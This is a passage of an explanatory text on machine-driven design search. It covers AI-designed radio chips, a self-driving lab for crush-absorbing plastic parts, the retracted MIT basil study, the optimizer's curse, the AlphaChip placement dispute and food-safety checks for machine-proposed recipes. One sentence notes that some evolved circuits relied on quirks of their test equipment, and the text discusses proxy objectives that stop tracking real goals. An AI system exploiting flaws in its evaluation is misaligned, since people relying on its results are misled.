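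For an area 300 micrometres on a side, the method took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods, a factor of about 5,000. SciTechDaily's *AI's Strange Chip Designs Are Faster, Smarter, and Game-Changing* (2025), a repost of Princeton's announcement, contrasts the minutes with the weeks that "conventional algorithms" may take. So the figure probably reflects how much faster the network is than a simulator, rather than an engineer.

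The six minutes also exclude the time needed to prepare the training data. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) applies the same method to a larger circuit with 15 × 15 pixels. Its network needed about 75,000 simulated circuits, which the team expanded to 600,000 examples. That is eight per circuit, the number of versions that rotating and mirroring a square grid gives. If a single computer ran the simulations at one minute each, they would take 52 days. If a search that uses the simulator directly takes 21 days per design, the network would save time only from the third design onward.

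### How the finished circuits performed

The team had a handful of the 2024 designs made. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* reports that their measured performance was similar to the networks' predictions. The measurements matter because the search selects layouts with excellent predicted performance, and some of those predictions will be excellent only because the network is wrong.

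The group's 2023 paper gives detailed measurements for an earlier circuit, a *power amplifier*, which strengthens a signal before it reaches the antenna. The program designed the amplifier's output matching network, the metal structure that passes power on from the transistors. The amplifier's maximum output was between 16.7 and 19.5 dBm, or roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts, at frequencies from 30 to 94 gigahertz. Its power-added efficiency was between 16% and 24.7%. The definition is

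efficiency = (output power − input power) / power drawn from the supply

For example, an amplifier that turns a 10-milliwatt signal into an 80-milliwatt one while drawing 350 milliwatts has an efficiency of 20%. The bandwidth is the most striking figure, because the range from 30 to 94 gigahertz is wider than its midpoint of 62. One amplifier could therefore serve many different uses.

The method also works for bigger circuits. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports a measured output of 44 ± 0.3 dBm, or about 23 to 27 watts. In a Doherty amplifier, one transistor handles weak signals and a second joins in for strong ones, so the metal connecting them has to suit both situations. For this amplifier, a neural network and an evolutionary search produced one pixelated structure that does several jobs normally done by separate parts.

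Sengupta says the Princeton structures give "previously unachievable performance" when connected with circuits. Measurements of the chips show that the designs work, but it is harder to show that people could not have matched them. A fair test would give a skilled engineer the same specification and manufacturing process, and a reasonable amount of time.

Sengupta told Princeton's press office that the system can produce faulty arrangements as well as efficient ones, including elements that don't work, and that "there are pitfalls that still require human designers to correct". The announcement gives no failure rate and no description of a faulty layout. The group had only a few selected designs made into chips, so their success can't show how often proposals fail. Discarding a bad proposal costs little if a simulation exposes it, and the usual checks before manufacture should catch more,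 but a fault that appears only in the finished chip costs much more.

### Letting the program choose the circuit

In the 2023 amplifier, the program shaped a piece of metal, and people planned the rest of the circuit. The program could not change the circuit's *topology*, meaning which components it has and how they connect. Sengupta's group added topology to the design space in *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025).

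The new system uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program makes a series of choices, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat choices that scored well. Here the program chooses the circuit topology and the component values. The earlier inverse-design method then produces the metal structures that link the components. The system turns an engineer's specification into the kind of layout file a chip factory needs. The paper reports that the group had chips made and measured them, and describes the designs as often "non-traditional and non-intuitive". A related paper, *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*, demonstrates power amplifiers between 30 and 120 gigahertz.

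Sengupta has since described the work in IEEE Spectrum, and Toohey (2026) summarises his article in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. The group now uses a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise step by step into a layout and produces a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes. Sengupta also says that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. He is describing his own group's chips, and the result depends a good deal on which circuits are compared and at which frequencies.

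### A search without training data

At the University of Southern California, Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi make equally odd-looking circuits without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), an article published by the university, describes their method. The program begins with a simple structure, such as a spiral, and divides the space around it into pixels on up to seven layers of metal. It flips a random pixel, runs a full simulation and keeps the change if performance improves. Otherwise, it undoes the change and tries another. A design takes days, while an expert team would take six months to a year.

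Tower Semiconductor made the chips in California using its standard processes. One power amplifier had an efficiency above 30% at the high frequencies that car radar uses. This isn't comparable with the Princeton amplifier's 16% to 24.7%, because that amplifier had to cover a huge range of frequencies, and engineers usually have to give up some efficiency to cover a wider range. Chenna and Hashemi have also made a *low-noise amplifier*, which strengthens a faint incoming signal. Each of its stages looks wrong by textbook standards, but Gruet reports that together they outperform conventional designs.

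Chenna puts the number of possible layouts for a single component at 10³²⁴, which corresponds to about 1,076 pixels, each with or without metal. Trying thousands of these layouts cannot establish that one is the best possible, although Gruet writes that the program runs until it finds the best possible design. If the program followed the keep-or-undo rule strictly, it could also get stuck, because there are almost 580,000 possible pairs of pixel flips and it would miss any that help only together. Chenna's program is one of a family of methods called *metaheuristics*, many of which avoid this problem by sometimes accepting a worse layout.

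Chenna chose this approach because he calculated that producing training data for a network would take several decades. That may well be right for seven layers, since each simulation is slow and pixels can affect each other in many more ways. Gruet gives a weaker reason, that no dataset could ever be large enough for so many possible layouts. But a network needs only a tiny fraction of them for training. The 15 × 15 grid in the Doherty amplifier allows about 10⁶⁸ layouts, and 75,000 simulations were enough to train a useful network. A network's usefulness depends on how well it predicts the behaviour of layouts it wasn't trained on, and one would have to test that for several layers of metal.

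### How much of the surprise comes from learning?

The strange shapes seem to come mostly from the search, because NASA's antenna and the USC circuits are as unfamiliar as the Princeton ones and were designed without a trained network. University of Waterloo's *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier* (2026) reports a similar result. The group represented parts of an amplifier as graphs, evolved both their connections and their component values without a starting template, and built a working 10-watt amplifier.

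Machine-designed layouts look strange partly because symmetric layouts are rare. A 10 × 10 grid of pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, and in only 2⁵⁰ of them, about one in 10¹⁵, does the left half mirror the right. Engineers like symmetry because it makes a circuit easier to think about and to calculate. A program that scores only performance will almost never produce a symmetric layout unless symmetry improves the score. We should therefore expect this kind of search to produce layouts that look like QR codes, whether they perform very well or only moderately.

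The network in the 2024 Princeton method mainly adds speed. It learned from simulated pixel patterns, so it also had no engineers' convention to copy, unlike the fuel-assembly model with its 16 absorber rods. It could still be wrong about patterns that differ from those in its training data.

A faster search can indirectly produce more surprises, because it can cover more of the design space and an engineer has time to try a specification that would otherwise take three weeks. The group's newer systems may also depend more on learning, since a trained model now proposes the topology or the layout. To separate the effects of speed and learning, someone would have to run a simulator-based search and a network-based search on the same specification and grid, give both the same computing time (including the time for the training data), and build the results. The groups have so far worked on different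 circuits, so their published figures can't be used to separate the two effects.

### Crushing 25,000 plastic parts

Simulators are accurate enough for metal on a chip, but they are poor at predicting how plastic folds, sticks and tears when it is crushed. *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested real parts, using a *self-driving laboratory*, a robotic system that chooses, makes and tests samples without a person at each step. Five 3D printers made small plastic parts, and a robot arm carried each part to a scale and then to a machine that crushed it. Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process chose what to print next. The system typically tested about 50 parts a day.

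The aim was to find a shape for protective equipment, which should absorb as much energy as possible without pushing too hard on whatever it protects. The team measured this as *energy-absorbing efficiency*:

Kₛ = (1/σₜ) ∫ σ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = εₜ

Here ε is the strain, the fraction of its height by which the part has been squashed, and σ(ε) is the stress, the force per unit area with which it pushes back. σₜ is the highest stress that the protected object can withstand, and εₜ is the strain at which the stress first exceeds σₜ. A perfect part would push back at exactly σₜ until it was completely flat, and would score 100%.

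Suppose the limit is 10 units. A part that resists with a steady 10 until it has lost 75% of its height, and then stiffens, scores 75%. A part that reaches 10, buckles, and then resists with only 5 until it has lost 80% of its height scores about 40%. A plain plastic tube behaves rather like the second part, and Snapp and colleagues' example scored 39.8%.

The search could distort the tube in many ways. The distance from its centre to its wall, at height z and angle φ, was

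r(z, φ) = r₀(z) [1 + C₄(z) cos 4(φ + φ₀(z)) + C₈(z) cos 8(φ + φ₀(z))]

The C₄ term gives the tube four lobes, the C₈ term adds eight smaller ones, and φ₀ twists the pattern as it rises. With height, thickness, width and taper, the design had eleven variables. Twelve settings for each would give about 740 billion shapes. The team also used seven plastics.

The best previous scores were 71.8% for balsa wood and 68.1% for a plastic foam, while 3D-printed structures typically scored below 50%. After more than 21,000 experiments, the laboratory crushed a part that scored 75.2%. It was made of polylactic acid, a common printing plastic that few people consider high-performance.

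The 75.2% is the best of thousands of measurements, so it is inflated by the optimizer's curse. When Snapp and colleagues reprinted the design, called Palm, it averaged 73.1%. A different design, Willow, averaged 73.3% over 15 copies. The record still stands, but the reliable margin over balsa is about 1.5 points, not 3.4. This result is more convincing than those of most of the food studies, few of which remade and retested their best recipe.

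### What the people did

The campaign included 25,387 experiments, of which 13,250 gave valid data. The team rarely chose individual parts by hand, but it monitored the results and changed the system several times. Snapp and colleagues highlight three of these changes.

| Before experiment | What the team noticed | What it changed | Best efficiency before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,829 | A part could score badly at one fixed stress limit for several different reasons | Recorded each part's best efficiency and the stress limit at which it occurred | 45% to 55% |
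| 15,678 | Many parts had the right mass but the wrong height, because the robot was removing them while they were warm | Cooled the parts before removal | 60% to 68% |
| 17,730 | The surrogate model kept underestimating the best parts | Fitted the model only to data near the best part so far | 70.6% to 75.2% |

The best score rose from 45% by about 30 points, and roughly three quarters of that rise followed these three changes. The program still found the shapes, and some of the improvement might have come anyway with more experiments. But it could not have detected that warm plastic was bending in the robot's grip, because nobody had made the removal temperature one of its variables. The first change also shows how much the objective matters, since the same printers and the same kind of search made rapid progress once the team gave the program a more informative measurement.

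Snapp and colleagues say that large jumps usually came from such an intervention or from a lucky choice by the program. They didn't set out to measure how much faster the system was than people or random testing, so the campaign can't show how much Bayesian optimisation contributed.

The objective also leaves out some things that matter in a helmet or a car. The machine crushed each part at two millimetres a minute, which is much slower than a crash. The group's other work found that slow tests can help predict performance under impact, but the 75.2% comes from a slow test. The plastic parts also stay crushed to about 23% of their original height, so they can protect only once. The best design in a rubbery plastic, Iroko, recovered almost all of its height within a minute but averaged only 53%.

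The printed walls have small ridges that the digital model leaves out. The search may have favoured designs that benefit from these ridges, as some evolved circuits have relied on quirks of their test equipment. If so, a factory-moulded part with the same nominal shape might perform differently.

### Does nobody understand these designs?

Sengupta said of the Princeton structures that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says he can't explain why his student's layouts are better than his own. There is no reason to doubt these experienced engineers about their own field, but it is less clear exactly what they don't understand.

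The physics is well known. The USC program runs a full electromagnetic simulation after every change, so Chenna and Hashemi can find out what any layout does and where its currents flow. But they don't have a short explanation that would let an engineer predict the effect of moving a piece of metal, or draw a good layout without running the search. Engineers use spirals and straight lines partly because such explanations exist for those shapes.

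A simple test might explain part of why these layouts work. An engineer could take a finished 10 × 10 layout, flip each pixel in turn and simulate the result, which needs only 100 simulations. Pixels that make no difference are probably left over from the random start, and the layout might look more familiar without them. Testing every pair of pixels would take another 4,950 simulations. Neither Princeton's announcement nor Gruet mentions such a test. It might not produce an explanation, particularly if the performance depends on many pixels acting together, but a strange-looking layout may still have one. Chenna says only that they have no explanation "at this point".

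Snapp and colleagues could partly explain the crushed tubes' performance after the fact. They found that every part scoring 70% or more was a tube of medium length with fairly thick walls, its diameter between 16 and 24 times the wall thickness. Using SHAP, the method that the beer researchers used to divide a prediction among a model's inputs, they attributed 90% of the improvement over a plain tube to the four lobes and the twist. The twisted lobes probably help by making the wall fold in many places and press against itself, which keeps the part from softening after it first gives way.

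SHAP explains the model's predictions rather than the behaviour of the plastic, so the mechanism is still partly a guess. Printing Willow without its twist, and then without its lobes, would test it directly. But the explanation is already useful for guiding the search. All the parts that scored 65% or more filled between 5% and 21% of their volume with plastic. A computer can calculate that fraction before a part is printed, so the team directed the search towards shapes in that range.

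The tube designs were probably easier to explain because their eleven variables had physical meanings. An engineer can reason about adding more twist, but not about putting metal in the fourth square of the seventh row. The people who set up a search choose its variables, so they have some control over how easy the results will be to explain. Using a grid of pixels allows more designs, including good ones that familiar features can't describe, but makes the results harder to explain.

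Being unable to explain a design matters most when someone wants to use it in new conditions. Willow lost much of its advantage when Snapp's team printed it in rubbery plastics, and the team could relate the loss to how stiff the plastic is and whether it bends permanently. An engineer who needs an unexplained amplifier to work at another frequency has to run the search again. The engineer can still reject a faulty layout, as Sengupta says people must, because a simulation or measurement can show that a circuit fails even if nobody can explain why the good ones work.

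## Why do some surprising results fail or stay in dispute when they are re-examined?

In 2019, researchers at MIT's Media Lab reported that a model-guided search had found a surprising way to grow more flavourful basil, by keeping the lights on 24 hours a day. MIT News' *The future of agriculture is computerized* described the plants as "likely more delicious than any you have ever tasted". The journal PLOS ONE retracted the paper two and a half years later. The experiment provided too little evidence to support the claim, but the retraction doesn't show that constant light is bad for basil.

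### Basil under constant light

Johnson, Meyerson and colleagues (2019), in *Flavor-cyber-agriculture*, grew basil indoors, in trays without soil, under computer-controlled lamps. They varied the hours of main light each day, the hours of ultraviolet light, and the brightness of the main lamp. Their objective was a *chemscore*, a weighted average of the levels of 17 aroma compounds relative to control plants. The study included no tasting, so it did not check how well this proxy matched flavour.

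Each of the three rounds had nine trays, three of them controls. In the first round, the team chose the recipes by hand and used 18 hours of light. In the second, a program chose six recipes to cover untried combinations, without using a model of flavour. Two of these recipes, both with 21 hours of light plus ultraviolet, produced over 50% more of the aroma compounds than the controls. Only the six recipes in the third round came from surrogate models. Many of them, all with between 22.5 and 24 hours of light, produced about double the controls' level.

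The models came from *symbolic regression*, an evolutionary search for short formulas that fit the data. The simplest useful formula was

y = cp

where y is the chemscore, p is the hours of light and c is a constant. If c is positive, the highest prediction is always at 24 hours, because a day has no more. The model had learned that more light went with higher scores, and the search followed that line to the edge of the design space. A grower who saw 21 hours do well might have tried 24 without a model.

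John de la Parra, a co-author, told MIT News, "You couldn't have discovered this any other way". But the paper cites an earlier study in which Skrubis and colleagues grew basil under 24-hour light. Johnson's team says it didn't know of that study when it ran the search. The plants in the earlier study weighed about 25% more than plants given nine hours of light. Skrubis and colleagues measured the proportions of the aroma compounds, not their total amount, so their study can't confirm the MIT result.

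Higher scores also may not mean that the plants made more aroma. In the MIT data, plants with more aroma per gram tended to be lighter. To use invented numbers, if a 50-gram plant and a stunted 25-gram plant each contained 50 milligrams of aroma compounds, the smaller plant would have twice the concentration and get a much higher score, although it had made no more aroma. A cook might still prefer it, but a grower would have half as much basil to sell.

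### One tray for each recipe

The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2021), gives several reasons. The most serious is that the team grew only one tray for each recipe. If a tray does well, the cause may be the recipe or something else about that tray, such as its place in the rack. The team also mixed leaves from four plants before analysing them, which left no record of how much the plants differed. In the second round it measured each mixture three times, but those repeats show only the instrument's error, not the variation between plants or trays.

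The journal's experts also thought the dataset too small for the paper's aims and expected non-linear models to overfit it. The authors disagreed, which is reasonable for the formula y = cp because it has only one constant to fit. But a simple formula doesn't help if the measurements behind it are unreliable, and the experts' complaint about replication applies to any model. PLOS ONE also found that the paper didn't report its methods and statistics in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and that the authors' later explanations only partly fixed this. Five of the six authors disagreed with the retraction and stand by the findings. The journal had no response from the sixth, de la Parra.

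The controls were also a weak point. The team compared each recipe with the controls from the same round, so unusually low controls would make every recipe in that round look good. If the controls contained 100 units of aroma but measured 70, a recipe with 140 units would appear to have doubled the aroma instead of raising it by 40%. In the third round, where all the doublings occurred, the team lost the data for one of its three controls. It estimated the missing values from the other two, using a formula fitted to the first two rounds. The formula had two unknowns and only two rounds to fit, so it matched them perfectly and no data remained to test it. Johnson and colleagues report similar modelling results with and without such adjustments.

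A better test would be fairly quick, since basil takes about five weeks to grow. Someone could grow several trays under 18 hours of light a day and several under 24, place them at random in the racks, and have people taste the leaves.

### The optimizer's curse

Even a well-run experiment tends to overstate how good its winner is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. This happens because the highest estimate usually reflects both a good option and a chance error in its favour.

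*Optimizer’s curse*, an explanatory article, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. More generally, if n options all have the same true value v and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, then

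average best score = v + τeₙ

where eₙ is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. It grows slowly as n rises. The table applies this to recipes that are all truly worth 0.85, scored by a panel with an error of 0.05.

| Recipes scored | eₙ | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.98 |

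In the yogurt study, the panel scored thirty of the program's recipes in each task but only ten of the food scientist's. Given the numbers in the table, that difference alone would put the program ahead by about 0.025. The program actually led by 0.142 (0.992 against 0.850). For luck of this kind to produce that gap, the panel's error would have to be about 0.28, or roughly 17 points when added up over the four attributes. An error that large isn't plausible, so this kind of luck can't explain why the program beat the scientist.

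The example also exaggerates the problem, because real recipes differ in quality. When one option is far better than the rest, it will probably win with or without luck. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced a set of figures for expected disappointment that had come from a faulty simulation. In the corrected figures, the disappointment still shrinks as the true values move further apart.

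One remedy is to pull every score towards the average before choosing. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which does this. In the simplest version,

adjusted score = m + [s² / (s² + τ²)] (y − m)

where y is the measured score, m is the average quality of the recipes and s is how much their true quality varies. Take a score of 0.95 when the average is 0.85 and the panel's error is 0.05. If the recipes' true quality also varies by 0.05, half of the apparent advantage is probably luck, and the adjusted score is 0.90. If it varies by 0.10, the adjusted score is 0.93.

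A Gaussian process that allows for noise makes the same adjustment. For a tasted recipe that resembles no other tasted recipe, this formula gives the model's exact prediction. For other recipes, the model also uses the scores of similar recipes. The cookie team's predicted best recipes therefore had some protection against a lucky tasting, but not against a mistake in the model.

### Why a model's errors are worst where the search goes

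Searching with a surrogate model is also subject to the winner's curse, because the search picks the design with the highest prediction, which may be an overestimate. The search compares far more designs than have been tested. Johnson and colleagues evaluated each basil formula at a million points on a grid, although the models were trained on data from only 18 trays.

Errors also tend to grow with distance from the data. Suppose a model rates 100 recipes similar to ones people have tasted and 100 that are very different, and every recipe has a true taste score of 5. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar recipes and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. If the errors are independent, the highest prediction averages about 5.25 among the familiar recipes and 7.5 among the unfamiliar ones. Even if the model's average error over all the recipes is zero, a search that picks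 the highest prediction will nearly always choose an unfamiliar recipe, and that recipe will nearly always taste worse than predicted.

A model's predictions beyond its data depend on the type of model. A standard Gaussian process gradually returns to its starting prediction, with more uncertainty. The beer model's curve went flat, and a formula such as y = cp keeps rising. Johnson and colleagues chose symbolic regression partly because it can extrapolate. They had only one batch left to choose, so they thought it worth following optimistic predictions into sparsely tested areas, but they warned that doing this over many rounds could waste resources at the extremes. This is a reasonable way to pick an experiment, but it is harder to get enough replication afterwards to find out whether the optimistic predictions were right.

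The most direct remedy is to test the winner again. The new score isn't biased upward, because it played no part in the selection. If the panel's error is 0.05, the average of four new tastings has an error of 0.025, provided the errors are independent. That average should exclude the original score, which would pull it upward. If the winner scored 0.95 but is really worth 0.85, combining the first score with four new scores that average 0.85 would give 0.87. Snapp's team retested its record-breaking plastic part and found that it was about two points less efficient than the first result.

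Another check is to hide some of the data from the model and see how well it predicts them. This can make the model look more reliable than it is when the hidden examples resemble the training data. The beer model predicted reviewers' scores for 75 unseen beers fairly well, but they were all commercial beers, like those it was trained on. A harder test is to hide all the examples from one part of the range of conditions. The basil team could have fitted its formulas without the trays that had the most light and then tried to predict the results for those trays, though with so few trays the test would have been very uncertain.

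The search can also penalise designs that are far from the data. One version subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the prediction, μ − cσ, which is the opposite of the rule Gupta's team used to explore. In the earlier cookie example, a familiar recipe was predicted at 5.1 ± 0.1 and a strange one at 4.8 ± 0.8. With c = 1, the familiar recipe gets 5.0 and the strange one 4.0. A *trust region* is a cruder version that forbids designs beyond a set distance from earlier ones. Johnson and colleagues used one in their second round.

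Such penalties make a search less likely to find non-obvious designs. In the fuel-assembly study, a strong penalty would have kept the search close to 16 absorber rods and away from the layouts that worked. It therefore seems sensible to reward uncertainty when choosing what to test and penalise it when choosing what to put into production.

### Google's chip layouts

Disputes can continue even when better data become available, as the long one over Google's AlphaChip has. AlphaChip arranges a chip's *macros*, large blocks such as memory arrays, before other software places the small components and connects everything. In a Nature paper of June 2021, Google researchers reported that it could produce layouts in under six hours that were better than or comparable to those of human experts on all the key measures. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier version of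 the work, compared AlphaChip's layouts with ones that a production team had refined over several weeks.

The program uses reinforcement learning to place macros one at a time on a grid. When all of them are in place, it calculates a cost from three terms. The public version gives density a weight of 1 by default, but outside testers later used 0.5 on the advice of Google engineers, which makes the formula

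cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Each term is a quick estimate on its own scale, and the program gets a higher reward for a lower total. The total is a proxy for what chip designers care about, which is the finished chip's power use, speed and size. They can only estimate those properly after hours of further computation. Google also trains the program on other chip blocks before it starts on a new one, which is called *pre-training*.

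The first challenge came from inside Google. In 2022 a group of its engineers wrote a paper arguing that *simulated annealing*, a method from the 1980s, did better. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps every improvement. It also accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

exp(−Δ/T)

where the "temperature" T falls steadily, so the search becomes pickier as it goes on. An internal committee decided that the data did not support the engineers' conclusions, and Google declined to publish the paper. Google later dismissed one of the engineers, who sued. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, say that they gave the committee simple scripts with which AlphaChip beat the annealing results.

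A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, published an outside test in 2023 in which AlphaChip did not beat established methods. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, drew on both critical studies and concluded that Google's method performed worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not run their method as Nature described it. They also objected that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had not disclosed that he was a co-author of the internal Google paper. The Association for Computing Machinery, which published Markov's article, has since attached an expression of concern to it while investigating his disclosures.

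The San Diego group then repeated its work with most of Google's objections in mind. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues published the results in late 2025 in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*.

| Google's objection to the 2023 test | The updated test |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from Google's own pre-trained model |
| 26 processes collecting experience, against 512 in Nature | 256 processes |
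| 8 graphics processors, against 16 in Nature | Still 8, with the batch size used in Nature |
| Training stopped too early | Up to 400 rounds of training instead of 200 |
| Only older manufacturing processes | Added 7-nanometre designs |

The group also improved the annealing program. Eighty copies now ran in parallel, and at regular intervals the best eight layouts replaced the rest.

Annealing produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine test cases and a lower proxy cost in six. AlphaChip did better in most cases on *total negative slack*, which adds up how late signals arrive. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine cases. For one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900, and the Cadence program fewer than three, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones.

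Cheng and colleagues also repeated runs on one small processor design, with annealing and with AlphaChip trained from scratch. Each of the ten annealing layouts had shorter wiring than any of the nine AlphaChip layouts, so luck is unlikely to explain that result. Timing varied far more between runs, with total lateness ranging from 60 to 355 nanoseconds for AlphaChip and from 37 to 141 for annealing. The main comparison happened to use the annealing run with 141, the worst of the ten, so the pre-trained AlphaChip, with 105, beat annealing on timing for this design even though annealing averaged 94. A single run of each method is too little evidence to compare them on timing.

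The updated test partly supports Google on pre-training. On a design with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed when trained from scratch but succeeded when it started from the pre-trained model. Annealing still reached a slightly lower cost on that design (0.693 against 0.707) and took 10 hours, compared with 189 for AlphaChip. On three smaller designs, pre-training saved little time.

### A proxy that stops helping near the top

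The San Diego group also tested whether a lower proxy cost leads to a better chip. It ran 30 layouts of the small processor, all with fairly low proxy costs, through the full design software. In about 70% of pairs, the layout with the lower proxy cost also had shorter final wiring. For timing, the proxy cost predicted the better layout barely more often than chance.

Goldie and colleagues had already objected to the 2023 study's similar check. They pointed out that machine learning often uses proxies that are only weakly correlated with the real goal, and that the check had left out layouts with high proxy costs. The second point is valid but limited. A proxy cost that can't rank good layouts may still separate them from terrible ones, so including the terrible ones would make the correlation look stronger. But an optimiser soon gets past the terrible layouts, and among the good ones the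 proxy gives little guidance on timing, so lowering the cost further may not make the chip any faster.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Google's strongest evidence comes from its own chips. According to Goldie and colleagues, three generations of its AI processors contain 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts, and another processor contains seven. They also report that in 2020 engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied, and produced the best layout more often than human experts did. The programs' licences prevented Google from publishing the full comparison.

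There is little reason to doubt that the layouts are good enough to manufacture. But their use in real chips doesn't show how well the best alternative would have done on the same blocks. Outsiders can't examine the blind comparison, which also predates the improved annealing program.

Nature investigated the paper and in September 2024 published an addendum rather than a retraction. Goldie and colleagues take this as vindication, and they quote an editor who told them "there is little that actually needs correcting". They also say that another team at Google reproduced the results. Kahng wrote a favourable commentary for Nature in 2021 but withdrew it in 2023. He also helped to develop one of the older programs that AlphaChip was meant to beat, so both sides have some stake in the dispute.

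As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of AlphaChip's results by an outside group. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many trial layouts and proposes learning from experts' layouts instead. Its title suggests that at least some researchers think expert-level placement has not yet been achieved.

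The evidence from the public tests now favours the critics. Google's claim about its own processors could still be true, because those blocks are secret and may suit AlphaChip better than the public designs do. Google's 2024 reply doesn't address the updated test, which came later. The company could narrow the disagreement by running AlphaChip on the public designs and releasing the layouts for others to measure. A critic named Madden, quoted in Communications of the ACM, also says Google could run the benchmarks itself if AlphaChip works.

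## How is a machine-proposed design checked before it is used?

Google used AlphaChip's layouts in its processors while researchers were still arguing about whether other methods do better. It could do this because a layout only has to meet the chip's requirements, even if a better one exists, and engineers can check most of those requirements before the chip is made. Food companies and builders also test new designs, but some of what they need to know takes years to find out or depends on people's tastes.

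### Recipes that nobody had tasted

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK’nSAVE launched a public recipe generator. According to PAK’nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), customers entered at least three leftover ingredients and the program wrote a recipe on the spot, so nobody could taste it first. NZ Herald reports that when Liam Hehir, a political commentator, entered water, bleach and ammonia, he received a recipe for an "aromatic water mix".

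Bleach and ammonia react to produce chloramine:

NaOCl + NH₃ → NH₂Cl + NaOH

Chloramine is a toxic gas, as the broadcaster SBS notes. Hehir was testing the program's limits, and few people would cook with bleach, but customers could add anything to the design space by typing it in. A simple list of permitted foods would have stopped this recipe.

The chain promised to "keep fine-tuning" the program and retired it in March 2025, after it had produced about 88,300 different recipes. At two minutes each, reading them all would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, so most of the checking has to be automatic. A list of permitted foods isn't enough, because it would still allow recipes that undercook chicken or skip the boiling that destroys a toxin in kidney beans.

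### From a laboratory yogurt to a shop

A company that sells packaged food makes the same recipe many times, so it can afford to check it thoroughly. Suppose such a company wanted to sell the best plant-based yogurt from the study described earlier.

Before anyone tastes a recipe, limits on each ingredient rule out absurd amounts, and an expert can reject other recipes, as the chefs in Google's cookie study could. An expert may spot a hazard or a kitchen problem that the program has no information about, but may also reject a good recipe because it looks wrong, as the baker Jeanette Harris would have done with her cardamom cookie.

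A factory heats and mixes yogurt differently from a laboratory, so the company would need to know whether the factory version tastes the same. A common method is the *triangle test*. Each taster gets three cups, two with one version and one with the other, and picks the odd one out. People who can't taste a difference pick correctly a third of the time, so 30 people guessing would average 10 correct answers. The result is significant at the usual 5% level only if at least 15 of the 30 answers are correct.

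Fewer than 15 correct answers don't show that the two versions taste the same. If one person in five can reliably taste the difference and everyone else guesses, the chance of a correct answer is

0.2 + 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.47

With that chance, a group of 30 reaches 15 correct answers only about 43% of the time, so more often than not the company would miss a difference that a fifth of its customers could taste. With 120 tasters, it would find the difference about nine times in ten.

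To learn which yogurt people like better, the company needs a *preference test*, usually with ordinary customers instead of a trained panel. If 61 out of 100 people choose the new yogurt, the result is statistically significant, even though 39 prefer the other one. The test should use new scores to avoid the optimizer's curse. Tasting a few spoonfuls still can't show whether people will want the yogurt after eating it every day for a month.

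### Shelf life, allergies and rare reactions

The tasting panel didn't score how well the yogurt keeps. Salt and acid slow the growth of microbes, and the search cut the salt and the lemon juice, so the better-tasting recipe may spoil sooner. In a *challenge test*, a laboratory adds harmful bacteria such as *Listeria* to the food and counts them over several weeks. The result applies only to the bacteria, temperature and packaging tested.

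For foods that slowly go stale, companies often save time by storing samples somewhere warm. They then estimate the normal shelf life as

shelf life = time in the test × Q^(ΔT/10)

Here ΔT is the temperature increase in degrees Celsius, and Q is the factor by which deterioration speeds up for every 10-degree increase. A dry seasoning that lasts four weeks at 40°C should last 16 weeks at 20°C if Q is 2, but 36 weeks if Q is 3. Q varies between foods, so a value from an old recipe may be wrong for an unusual new one. The method doesn't suit the yogurt, because the heat would melt its coconut fat and different microbes would grow.

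Allergens are easier to check because the law lists the main ones, nine in the United States and fourteen in the European Union. Someone compares each ingredient with the list and finds out what else the factory's equipment handles. This check would catch the yogurt's soy protein, but it can miss an allergen that isn't on the list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped counting coconut as a major allergen in January 2025, although some people react to it.

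Tasting panels are far too small to find rare reactions. If n people eat a food and none reacts, the true reaction rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 3% for a panel of 100. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people with no reactions, and a tasting of that size would still miss a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

### Which ingredients need approval?

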